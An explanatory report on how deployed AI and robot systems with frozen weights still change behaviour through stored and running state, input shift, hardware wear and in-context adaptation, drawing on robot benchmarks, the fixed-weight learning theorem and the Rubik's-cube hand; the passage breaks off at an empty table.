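# How deployed systems with fixed weights change behaviour, and how unintended learning is detected in fielded robots

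## What is fixed in a frozen system and what can still change

Engineers usually train and test a neural network before they install it in a machine such as a warehouse arm, a robot vacuum cleaner or a satellite. The network's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, then stay the same. A *frozen system* is a deployed system whose weights and program nobody changes in service, though other things in it may change. Its behaviour next month can still differ from its behaviour on the day of the test. *Behavioural drift* is any change over time in what a deployed system does, whatever the cause, and some drift amounts to learning that nobody planned.

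*Weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, has about 23 million of them, which take up 94 MB according to *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023). In a robot, the network is usually the *policy*, the rule that chooses the next action. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

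Besides its weights, a system usually holds some information about what has happened to it. *Running state*, such as the last few camera frames or the text so far in a chatbot's conversation, lasts while the system operates and is lost when it restarts. *Stored state*, such as maps, logs, counters, calibration values and files of notes, survives a restart. Switching a robot vacuum off and on again clears its running state but keeps its map of the flat.

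### Why the weights stay as they are

Some systems can only be updated remotely, which limits how much engineers can change. The network on the satellite PhiSat-1 is limited to 5 MB so that engineers can update it by radio, and ResNet50 is nearly nineteen times that size. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) calculates that sending a complete vision program in its software container to a different satellite, over a link of 200 kilobits per second, needs about 10.7 hours of transmission. Because that satellite is only in contact with the ground now and then, the upload takes roughly two weeks. A patch for a 10% change in the code is tens of kilobytes and uploads in seconds. Weights are harder to update, because links this slow cannot carry gigabytes of data, and an update can be that large even if engineers send only the differences. The cloud-detection paper's solution is to change a small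 number of weights and transmit only those, so systems described as impossible to upgrade can often be upgraded a little.

Other systems stay as they are because a regulator approved them that way. In its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the US Food and Drug Administration noted that the AI medical devices it had allowed onto the market so far typically had "locked" algorithms, and that changing an algorithm beyond its original authorisation would probably require another review before sale. This gives manufacturers good reason to leave a working product unchanged.

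A product's behaviour can also change when its maker shuts down the online service. The German company Vorwerk closed its robot-vacuum subsidiary Neato in 2023 and promised five more years of online service. Two years later the servers were going offline too, after which owners could start the machines only by hand, according to heise online's *Vorwerk subsidiary Neato shuts down cloud server, hoovers lose functions*. The product-review site Vacuum Wars lists over-the-air software updates, map storage and no-go zones among the losses. The shutdown therefore removed stored state as well as ending upgrades. A vacuum that has lost its no-go zones can drive into places it used to avoid, even though its program is the same.

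Freezing the weights also helps evaluators. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for language models as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It argues that a safety evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next version, because the model tested is also the model in use. This is true of the weights, but it holds for the whole system only if nothing else in it retains the effects of past operation, and in a robot something nearly always does. The post treats memory as a milder problem than learning in the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Deletion is easier, but someone first has to find out that the document caused the problem.

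### Two fixed functions

Some notation makes the point exact. Divide time into steps. At step t the system receives an observation o(t) and holds a state s(t), which covers both running and stored state. Everything outside the computer goes into w(t), the condition of the world, including the robot's own lenses, wheels and joints. Each step then has three parts:

1. The policy π draws an action: a(t) ~ π(· | o(t), s(t)).
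2. The world responds, and produces the next observation: w(t+1), o(t+1) ~ P(· | w(t), a(t)).
3. An update rule U produces the next state: s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t), o(t+1)).

This is close to the scheme in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024), a survey of control methods for machines that see only part of their surroundings. The simplest update rule in the survey keeps a window of recent observations and actions, dropping the oldest as a new one arrives. Sinha and Mahajan include the latest observation in the state. This report keeps it separate because the definition of learning will need a symbol for the present situation.

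Describing a frozen system requires a rule for updating its memory as well as a policy. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, specifies an agent by two functions, one that selects an action from memory (π) and one that updates the memory (U). Freezing the weights and the program fixes both functions, but s, o and w can still change, and the action depends on s and o.

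Freezing the weights fixes how the system responds to a complete history. Each state depends on the one before it, so unrolling the update rule gives the present state as a fixed function of everything the system has observed and done since it started. Computer scientists use the word "deterministic" in the same way. In *deterministic algorithm*, an entry in a dictionary of computing terms, Black explains that for an algorithm that keeps information between inputs, "the input" means everything since the algorithm left its initial state. A deterministic machine can therefore treat the same cardboard box differently on Monday and on Friday, because its history has changed in between.

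Some official and academic definitions of "locked" or "frozen" exclude systems with memory, even if their weights never change. The FDA paper calls an algorithm locked if it gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, reserve "frozen" for systems that carry nothing from one query to the next. They divide systems with fixed weights and some memory into two further classes, according to whether the memory ends with the session (running state) or outlasts it (stored state). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, points out that even a locked algorithm may contain random steps, and that a user may be able to change its operating point, the setting that trades missed cases against false alarms.

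*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested how much state alone can change behaviour in text-based agents, which are language models with a written memory and no body to wear out. The memory follows the update rule M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ), where M is the memory, H is the dialogue of the latest session and θ is the memory system's parameters, including the model that maintains the memory. At set points the agent answered a fixed list of questions, which did not alter its memory. Across six models and ten memory systems, over timelines of 50 to 200 sessions, accuracy tended to fall, at a rate that varied with the memory system. In some runs the researchers replaced the model partway through, so those agents were not frozen. In the other runs, the growing memory was enough to change the answers.

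### A gripper with one number of memory

Take a robot gripper with two rules, both fixed for good at the factory:

m = m + 0.2(e − m)

force = 10 + 5m newtons

e is 1 if the last object slipped and 0 otherwise. The number m is the gripper's whole state. The first rule is U and the second is π. Suppose m starts at 0 and five objects slip in a row.

| Slips so far | m | Force on the next object (N) |
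|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 11.80 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 12.95 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 13.36 |

After n slips in a row, m equals 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so the force approaches 15 N without reaching it. No rule has changed, so an engineer who compared the program with the factory copy would find them identical. But a wine glass that cracks at 12 N would survive the acceptance test and break on the first grip after the third slip.

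The force depends on the order of events as well as their number. After five slips, five good grips bring m back down to 0.220 and the force to 11.10 N. In the reverse order, the force ends at 13.36 N. A maintenance log that recorded only "ten grips, five slips" would be identical for both grippers.

Clearing m restores the full 10 N at once because m is the only part of the gripper that stores its history. Few larger systems keep their history in one place. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, ran a small experiment on a text-based agent that had a self-description file and a memory. The original file asked for careful, hedged answers. Tallam replaced it with one that asked for quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under the new file, and then restored the old file without clearing the memories. A second language model scored how decisive the answers were. The score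 was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 under the new file and 5.4 after the old file returned, so (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68 of the shift remained. The experiment used only five test tasks and one model family, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but an incomplete return is what we would expect from the notation when an operator resets one part of s and leaves another.

### Where a change can come from

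When π is fixed, the system's choice of actions can change only by chance or because o or s changes.

| Cause of drift | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs and hardware | w, and through it o | Low winter sun in the camera; worn gripper pads |
| Running state | The part of s that a reset clears | Recent frames held in a network's activations |
| Stored state | The part of s that survives a restart | A map; the gripper's m, if the controller saves it to disk |
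| Altered surroundings | w, as a result of earlier actions | A vacuum pushes a chair aside and later takes a new route |

A worn motor can turn the same command into a different movement, so a bystander sees a change even though a(t) is the same. A fault in the computer can mean that the machine no longer runs the π its makers installed. The last row of the table describes a *feedback loop*, a process in which a system's actions change its later inputs. Wear also comes partly from the robot's own actions, but it belongs with hardware because the remedy is a new part.

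The causes also combine. Worn pads make more objects slip, and the slips raise m, so the gripper squeezes harder. Fitting new pads removes the original cause, but the extra force remains until enough good grips or a reset brings m down.

### When drift counts as learning

*Unintended learning* is a change in how a system responds to the same situation, caused by its experience in service and not designed or approved by anyone. The first half of this definition, that experience changed the response, can be tested by holding the present situation constant, varying only the past, and comparing the actions. If two histories leave the system in states s and s′, it has learned something wherever π(· | o, s) differs from π(· | o, s′) for the same observation o. Where the policy involves chance, the comparison needs many trials, because two actions may differ by chance alone. Learning in this sense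 includes changes for the worse, such as when an agent gives worse answers because its memory has filled up.

The definition depends on what counts as part of "the present situation". Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a calculator that prints 1 or 2 according to how an operator magnetised a tape ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape can predict the output from the machine's present condition alone, while one who cannot see it has to say that the machine has a memory. For Ashby, the two observers are describing different machines, one with the tape and one without. Krippendorff's *Memory*, a dictionary entry from the same tradition, adds that past events can affect later ones only through physical traces that persist.

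For a fielded robot, the present situation must therefore mean what lies outside the computer, namely the object, the scene and the instruction. If it included the state s, no frozen system could count as having learned, because the same o and s always give the same π. The state carries the effect of past experience, so someone who reads m = 0.672 from the gripper's controller can predict a force of 13.36 N without knowing about any past slips. When the state consists of thousands of network activations instead of m, reading it reveals much less, and it is more practical to compare the robot's behaviour after different histories.

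*Input shift*, a change in the observations compared with those in training or testing, is something else. The satellite cloud detector is a clean case. Its makers train it before launch on images that differ from those it will collect in orbit, and expect its accuracy to suffer. Show it the same image in its first week and in its third year, however, and the answer is the same. Its surroundings have changed and its response to any given image has not. The same goes for a robot that has rearranged the furniture, if putting the furniture back also brings back the old behaviour. (Telling these cases apart in the field takes specific tests, since an operator rarely gets to repeat a situation exactly.)

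Adaptation that the designers wanted passes the same-situation test, and only the second half of the definition excludes it. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a text-based agent with fixed weights stored verdicts and corrections from its earlier work. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on single attempts 2.6 times as often as a version that looked things up in an unchanging library. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested language models with either neutral or biased memories and measured how much more often the biased ones degraded the models' use of software tools. Every model tested got worse, and a small share of biased memories could cause nearly the full degradation. In both studies, stored experience changed later actions while the weights stayed fixed, but only the change in the first study was intended.

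The gripper's designers wrote the rule for m and presumably wanted a firmer grip after a slip, but they may not have approved 13.36 N on a wine glass. Approving an update rule doesn't seem to mean approving every state the rule can reach. Tallam worries about this kind of drift, in which each update is reasonable but nobody authorised their combined effect. The gripper's designers could at least have worked out the 15 N ceiling in advance and decided whether to accept it. A trained network, however, may have acquired its update rule through training. Such a network can learn in service with its weights fixed, using a rule that no engineer wrote down.

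## Changed surroundings and worn hardware

A robot can get worse at its job without learning anything. A rearranged table or a slipped camera mount is enough to change its actions, even straight after a restart. An engineer would normally rule out such causes before suspecting that the robot has learned something.

### The same policy in a different scene

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars, crashed on its 72nd flight in January 2024. It had no trained policy and navigated with conventional software that tracked features such as rocks and sand ripples in pictures of the ground. SpaceNews reported that the project's engineers blamed "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep slopes. This is a simple case of input shift, in which the ground had very few features for the software to track.

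Measuring how much a shift harms performance takes two otherwise identical runs, which are hard to arrange outside a simulator. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERO-MAX* with simulated robot arms doing tabletop tasks. They recorded an undisturbed run, then restarted the simulator from the same state and replayed the recorded actions until the gripper came near its target. At that point they changed one thing in the scene and let the policy continue. They built 8,000 such pairs, 1,000 for each of eight kinds of change, and ran fourteen policies on all of them. Eight were VLAs, and the other six also learn to predict how a scene will develop.

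Every policy did worse overall after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The losses for each policy varied greatly with the kind of change (a minus sign marks a gain).

| Change during the task | Median loss (points) | Range across the fourteen policies |
|---|---|---|
| Target object moved | 40.7 | 23.9 to 52.5 |
| Camera shifted | 29.4 | −0.9 to 55.9 |
| Noise in the camera image | 27.0 | 17.3 to 67.9 |
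| Destination moved | 24.8 | 13.8 to 52.4 |
| Distracting objects added | 12.7 | 3.5 to 26.3 |
| Obstacle placed in the way | 4.4 | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| Visual theme of the scene changed | 2.6 | 0.0 to 24.4 |
| Lighting switched | 0.6 | −0.7 to 7.6 |

These figures suggest that lighting changes are a minor problem for most policies and that a slightly moved camera is a serious one, though a simulated lamp is a milder test than low sun shining into a lens. Some of the drop in performance may also come from tasks that the change made impossible. Automatic checks screened the altered scenes, but a human audit of whether the robot could still finish each task is incomplete.

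A policy can also be fragile even if it loses few points. SmolVLA lost the fewest, 11.0, but it had little to lose because it succeeded in only 26.1% of undisturbed runs. The change made it fail 56.1% of the runs it would otherwise have completed, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2, the most successful policy.

Tests that change conditions mid-task do not quite match drift over weeks. If a cleaner knocks the camera overnight, for example, the robot starts its next task with the wrong view. Zhang and colleagues tested three policies, applying the same camera shift either at the start of a task or partway through.

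| Policy | Original view | Shifted partway | Shifted from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 72.6% | 68.8% |

All three did worse when the view was shifted from the start, presumably because a late change comes after the robot has already made some progress. The main results may therefore understate the effect of a permanently displaced camera. Even with a quarter of the shift, X-VLA reached only 36.0% when the view was shifted from the start.

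In another test, Zhang and colleagues cleaned up noisy images before passing them to X-VLA, which they did not retrain. Over 300 cases, this raised the success rate after the noise began from 40.7% to 47.7%, closing about a quarter of the gap to the undisturbed runs. Only the images differed, so the input must have caused at least that much of the loss.

None of the eight changes puts a person in the scene, although people cause several of them by moving a mug or bumping a tripod, and the robot can cause them too. People also word their requests differently. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a second simulated benchmark with seventeen policies, found that paraphrasing the instructions had little effect on most of them. π0.5, for example, succeeded in 93.3% of runs with or without the rewording. But models that scored well on the standard tasks also moved in nearly the same way when given meaningless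 tokens instead of an instruction, so some of this tolerance may come from ignoring the words.

### How a small error grows

When a robot makes an error, its arm moves wrongly and changes the next image it receives, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Whether the robot's error then shrinks or grows depends on the kind of fault.

Suppose an arm is x millimetres from its target. At each step it reads its distance and moves back by 80% of the reading:

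x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.8 × reading(t)

With a correct reading, each step removes 80% of the error, so an error of 10 mm falls to 2 mm and then to 0.4 mm. If the motor weakens and delivers only 70% of each commanded movement, each step removes 56% of the error, which falls from 10 mm to 4.4, 1.9 and then 0.9 mm. The arm still reaches the target, but more slowly. If the camera mount slips instead, so that every reading is 3 mm too high, the arm settles 3 mm past the target, because the reading there is zero.

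Late readings are worse. The arm starts at rest, 10 mm away, and the table shows its position in millimetres when the readings are fresh, one step old or two steps old.

| Step | Fresh | One step old | Two steps old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
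| 7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |

The arm keeps correcting an error that it has already removed. The resulting swings die away if the readings are one step old, but grow if the readings are two steps old. In the second case, the arm is more than twice as far off after eight steps as it was at the start. Correcting by less than about 62% of the reading would make even these swings die out.

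Something similar happened to Ingenuity on its sixth flight, in May 2021. About 54 seconds in, the helicopter lost a single camera image, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp, according to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. The navigation software used the timestamp to predict what the camera should be seeing, and treated any mismatch as an error in its estimate of the helicopter's position, speed or tilt. With the timestamps wrong, it kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter rocked back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about 5 metres of the intended spot, partly because its designers had allowed a wide margin for timing errors. They had also programmed it to stop using camera images during the last part of the descent, which ended the rocking.

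A trained policy may not correct its errors as reliably as the arm in the example. An early mistake can lead it into positions that its training hardly covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, after the researchers moved an object, some policies kept reaching for the place where it had usually been in training.

### Faults in calibration, timing and actuation

The same benchmark injects faults into the robot itself. Some, like a misaligned joint, last for the whole task, and others, like a delay, are momentary. These are success rates for four of its policies, averaged over four groups of tasks and rounded to whole percentages.

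| Fault | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | X-VLA | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 93 | 95 | 98 |
| Robot calibration wrong throughout | 90 | 91 | 36 | 93 |
| Camera offset throughout | 15 | 0 | 20 | 38 |
| Control timing wrong throughout | 0 | 1 | 72 | 4 |
| Brief delay | 80 | 88 | 98 | 88 |
| Arm and gripper briefly out of step | 70 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Command briefly repeated | 70 | 83 | 94 | 71 |

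Lasting timing faults did the most damage, as we would expect from the toy arm. Under these faults, fifteen of the seventeen policies succeeded in at most 5% of runs. This category includes both fixed delays and changes to how often the robot acts or replans, so delay alone did not cause the low success rates. Brief timing and command faults did far less damage, since a policy that soon gets good information again can often recover.

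Calibration errors include an offset in a joint's zero position or in the assumed location of the gripper's tip. These errors barely affected three of the four policies, and a wrist camera may be part of the reason. It shows where the hand is relative to the object, so a policy can steer by sight even when the joint readings are off. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without wrist images fell from 89% to 41% under the same fault. But when the cameras were displaced instead, that version scored 65%, compared with 15% for the version with wrist images.

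These figures depend on the test as well as the policy. With a displaced camera, π0.5 never succeeded in this benchmark but succeeded in about half of its runs in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two benchmarks used their own camera offsets and ran the policy with different settings. It is hard to apply either figure to a particular robot until someone has measured how far that robot's camera has moved.

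Faults can also be much worse in combination. Five policies scored between 70% and 88% when the researchers altered the fit between an object and its container, and between 87% and 99% when they recoloured the object. With both changes at once, all five scored between 9% and 13%. The two changes may really interact, or the combination may have made most of the benchmark's eight tasks infeasible. Infeasible tasks would explain why five quite different policies all scored close to 12.5%, which is one task in eight.

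The benchmark does not vary friction, stiffness or damping, which change as a joint wears, so it does not test wear itself. Its faults resemble some effects of wear, such as a joint that has lost its zero position.

### Worn parts and a rebuilt hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how parts of a five-fingered, tendon-driven robot hand broke over time at OpenAI, and the repairs that followed. A larger wrist pulley made the wrist tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last about five to ten times as long. Some experiments used a Rubik's cube with built-in angle sensors, whose readings were off by 5.9 degrees on average. To check whether the sensors were getting worse, an operator turned each face through a full circle, stopping every 90 degrees to compare the true angle with the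 reading.

The team also retested an old policy on the hand. In earlier work, it had turned a block to one requested orientation after another, and a trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. The unchanged policy averaged 18.8 successes in the original ten trials and 4.0 in ten trials on the 2019 setup.

| | Successes in each trial | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
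| Original | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Re-run | 17, 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 2 |

Ten trials is a small sample when single results range from 1 to 50. The standard errors are 5.4 and 1.7, so a rough 95% confidence interval puts the drop between 2 and 27 successes. The decline is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. More trials would narrow the interval but would not reveal the cause, because all the changes to the setup happened together between the two sets.

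Akkaya and colleagues presume that the policy did worse because both the physical setup and the simulation had changed. The change in the simulation can explain why the policy's simulated score also fell, from 43.4 to 33.8. It can't directly affect a finished policy on a real hand, although it could do so indirectly if the team had retrained the vision network that locates the block. The most likely cause of the worse performance on the real robot is therefore the hand, yet most of the known changes to it were improvements. Besides the new tendon parts, the fingertips had more rubber for grip, and the engineers had manually reset the motors' torque limits to avoid breakages. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about wear. It suggests that a policy can come to depend on the details of one body, so that a repair may harm its performance as much as a fault would.

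The team also trained a new policy using the old, hand-chosen range of simulated variations, and it averaged 2.7 successes on the changed hand. A policy trained for much longer on a far wider range averaged 32.0, again over ten trials. Wide training seems to help a policy tolerate a changed body, partly because a policy trained this way can adapt during use through its running state.

### The software and chips that run the model

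A policy may also run on a remote server, where the software and chips can change while the weights stay the same. Two documented cases concern Anthropic's text model Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler fault on one type of chip, sometimes discarded the most probable next word. It depended on unrelated operations running before or after, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In spring 2026, users of the company's coding tool complained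 again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short. Neither system was strictly frozen, because engineers had changed the program around the model, but a check of the weights alone would have found nothing wrong.

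## Learning in the running state of a network with fixed weights

A policy trained on many simulated bodies and objects may adjust to the particular body it controls or object it handles while it runs. Engineers call this *in-context adaptation*. It changes the running state and leaves the weights fixed.

### A learning rule carried out in activations

Take again the arm whose weakened motor delivers only 70% of each commanded movement. Its controller could make up for the fault by estimating g, the distance the arm really moves for each centimetre commanded. After commanding x centimetres and observing a movement of y, it corrects the estimate:

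g ← g + 0.5 × (y − g × x) × x

The bracketed term is the error in the predicted movement. Suppose g starts at 1, the correct value for a healthy motor, and the controller commands 1 cm four times.

| Command | Predicted movement (cm) | Actual movement (cm) | g afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.700 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.719 |

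If the controller divides every intended distance by g, it now commands 1.39 cm to travel 1 cm, and the arm moves 0.97 cm. With the original estimate, the arm would have moved 0.70 cm.

In ordinary training g would be a weight, and the formula is a standard training step. But g can also be an *activation*, the changing output of a neuron. A neuron can hold a value by feeding its output back to itself through a connection of weight 1, while a second connection of weight 0.5 adds the correction. Both weights stay constant as g changes. A network with loops like this is called *recurrent*. (The gripper's m followed a rule of the same form, except that its engineers wrote it by hand.)

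The network now has to multiply two activations, g and x, but a connection can only multiply an activation by a fixed weight. Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, performed this multiplication with a sub-network of 13 neurons and 30 connections. When they encoded the signals as random pulses, 2 neurons and 5 connections were enough.

### The fixed-weight learning theorem

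In 1991 Cotter and Conwell proved that the same thing can be done for learning algorithms in general. As Younger and Redd state the theorem, for any network and learning algorithm that changes its weights, there is an equivalent network with fixed weights that can learn everything the original can. The equivalent network is always recurrent, even if the original was not.

In outline, the proof relies on universal approximation, the result that a large enough network can imitate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired. One step of a learning algorithm is a function that takes a network's current weights, an example and the correct answer, and returns new weights. A second network can therefore imitate that step. If the second network's output feeds back into its input, the first network's weights circulate as activations and improve, while the second network's own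 weights stay fixed.

The theorem assumes that a learning algorithm already exists and that the network has enough neurons to imitate it accurately. The network also needs the feedback the algorithm would have used, so it cannot learn from its errors if it receives no information about them after deployment.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not how to find them. Training might never reach them, or might settle on a simpler solution that does equally well on the training tasks. Younger and Redd instead built a known learning procedure into their networks. They split backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, into small sub-tasks, trained or hand-designed a sub-network for each, and joined the sub-networks by hand, which they describe as slow and error-prone. One of the resulting networks, with 29 neurons and 100 connections, could work out an unknown number between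 −4 and 4 from examples of a formula containing it. It took about 13 examples on average, a rate comparable to that of ordinary backpropagation with changing weights. Light passing through a filter did the multiplications, and the filter's shades of grey represented the weights. Younger and Redd point out that the filter could be made of 35 mm film, which would fix the weights permanently once the film was developed.

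Tyukin, Prokhorov and van Leeuwen (2007), in *Adaptive classification of temporal signals in fixed-weights recurrent neural networks*, proved a related result about recognising a signal that depends on an unknown number. Their proof begins with a search in which a guess at the number sweeps back and forth over the possible values. The guess moves at a speed proportional to the mismatch between the predicted and observed signals, and stops when the mismatch is small enough. A recurrent network can only approximate this search, and even a small inaccuracy could completely change the search's long-run behaviour. Tyukin and colleagues therefore altered the search so that the guess never fully stops. It stays near the right value for as long as the designer needs, then moves slowly away and later returns.

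Their proof requires the noise to be small and different values of the unknown number to produce noticeably different signals within a fixed time. They give an example that fails the second condition, an input that falls silent for longer and longer stretches, during which there is nothing to learn from. Similarly, a robot arm cannot work out how slippery a box is before touching it.

### Training a network to learn

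Training can produce a fixed-weight learner if researchers set it up for that purpose. Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, did so with simulated recurrent networks of 500 to 3,000 neurons. Their simplest task was to produce a sine wave, and it had three stages:

1. **Pretraining.** The researchers trained the network's output weights on waves with periods of 10, 15 and 20 time units. One output produced the wave. Another, called the context, produced a constant number that identified it. For part of the time, the network also received its own error as an input.
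2. **Learning.** They fixed all the weights and chose a wave with a new period. The error input pushed the network's activity into a new cycle, similar to those from pretraining but with a different context value.
3. **Testing.** They removed the error input and held the context at its recent average. The network went on producing the new wave.

Holding the context steady preserves what the network has learned. When the researchers removed the error input without holding the context steady, the network's activity settled into a cycle close to one from pretraining. What the network had learned therefore depended on a single number, the context, as in the arm example, although the cycle involves the whole network.

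The networks could learn more than a repeating pattern. In another task, Klos and colleagues taught a network to imitate a pendulum of unfamiliar mass pushed by a random force. They then switched to a force that rose and fell linearly, and the network still predicted the motion correctly. It had presumably learned how that pendulum responds to a push, since it could not replay movements it had seen while being taught.

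These results depended on help from the researchers, who supplied an error signal and, in pretraining, a label for each task. A robot policy trained only to do its job usually gets neither.

### The robot hand and its cube

Akkaya and colleagues gave their robot hand's policy a recurrent layer of 1,024 units and rewarded it for moving a cube towards a requested position. Friction, gravity, cube size and other physical properties varied between simulated worlds, but the policy did not receive their values. The team suspected that the policy would learn to infer them during use, and tested this in simulation with the policy for the Rubik's cube.

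They ran 10,000 trials of up to 50 flips, where a flip brings a different face of the cube to the top. The first flip was the slowest. The time per flip then fell by roughly 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds, and failures became rarer. The average times include only trials that completed all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest worlds would have counted towards the averages for early flips but not later ones, and even a policy that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up.

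The speed-up alone is not conclusive, because each trial began with the cube in a random position and the policy may have saved some of the 1.6 seconds by settling the cube in the hand. To isolate the effect of memory, the team interfered with some trials after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

In one set of trials, researchers erased the network's running state and changed nothing else. The next flip took longer, and flip times then fell again. Since only the running state had changed, it must have held something that helped. The slowdown was smaller than the one at the start of the trial, and failures stayed close to zero, presumably because the cube was already well placed.

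In a second set, they kept the running state and redrew the properties of the simulated world. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but the policy failed more often than it did after a wipe. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it was still acting in ways that suited the old world. If so, an outdated running state can be worse than an empty one, which is a reason to clear it after a robot is repaired.

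In a third set of trials, they disabled a random joint partway through. Failures jumped, then gradually declined as the policy adapted, but its performance never quite reached the level seen when the joint was disabled from the start. The running state might have become hard to change, or the policy might have had less time to learn about the fault. Wiping the state when the joint failed would help to separate these explanations.

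The team also trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to test whether the running state held information about the world. The probe read the state and predicted whether a property such as cube size was above or below average. At the start of a trial it did little better than guessing, but within seconds it was right about cube size more than 80% of the time. A finer probe chose among eight ranges of size. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits, which is guessing, to about 2 bits, equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely ranges to four.

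The probe predicted mass less accurately for the Rubik's cube policy than for a policy that turned a plain block. Akkaya and colleagues think this is because the second policy tosses the block, which makes the block's mass matter more. A probe can show only that information is present in the state. The slowdown after the policy's state was wiped shows that the policy uses some of that information.

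Tests on the real hand also provide some evidence. The team put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not been trained under any of these conditions, but it still managed several flips and rotations in each. The team did not measure how much its performance dropped, or how much of its resilience came from adaptation.

### Why varied training encourages adaptation

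If every training world is the same, one fixed way of acting is enough. Memory becomes useful when the right action depends on something the robot cannot see. *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a physical example, in which a robot casts an object across a table so that it stops between two lines. The object's underside is either Teflon, which needs a cast of 1.4 metres per second, or electrical tape, which needs 2.2. A policy without memory always cast at about 1.8, which is wrong for both, and failed in 95% of episodes. A policy with memory can use the first cast to identify the surface.

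With only two surfaces, a network might memorise one solution for each. Akkaya and colleagues argue that this becomes impossible as the variety of training conditions grows, because a network has limited capacity and a general method of adjusting needs less of it. Their training program, *automatic domain randomization*, therefore kept increasing the variety. It began with one simulated world that matched measurements of the real hand. It then widened the range of a property when the policy performed well at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the policy performed badly there.

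They then compared how well a probe could read cube size from four block-turning policies after 4.8 seconds. The widths below are averages over all the varied properties, calculated from the team's measure of variety.

| Policy | Training time (days) | Typical width of the ranges | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 4.37 | 2.1 times as wide | 0.75 |
| Large | 13.76 | 2.7 times as wide | 0.79 |
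| XL | Longer, at larger scale | 3.3 times as wide | 0.83 |

The trend fits the argument but does not prove it. The first three policies are snapshots of a single training run, so those trained on more variety had also trained for longer, and longer training alone could improve the running state. A better test would train several policies for the same time on different amounts of variety, then probe each one.

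### Robot policies that adapt in 2026

More recent work trains for adaptation directly. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory module to existing VLAs. Besides images and instructions, the module receives the robot's previous actions, a reward for success and a marker for the end of each attempt. In training, it learns to predict the next action in records of policies that were improving, kept in their original order. This teaches it to act better as its own record grows, with all weights fixed during use.

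On twelve simulated tasks, the version built on the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 63.4% of runs, compared with 50.9% for π0.5 alone. The average gain was 12.4 percentage points over all twelve tasks and 7.3 on the six absent from the module's training. These gains overstate what the policy learned during use, because the module had extra training as well as memory. The change from one attempt to the next is a fairer measure. Shi and colleagues report it for a real arm putting fruit into a bowl or onto a plate. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of successes.

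| | π0.5 alone | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
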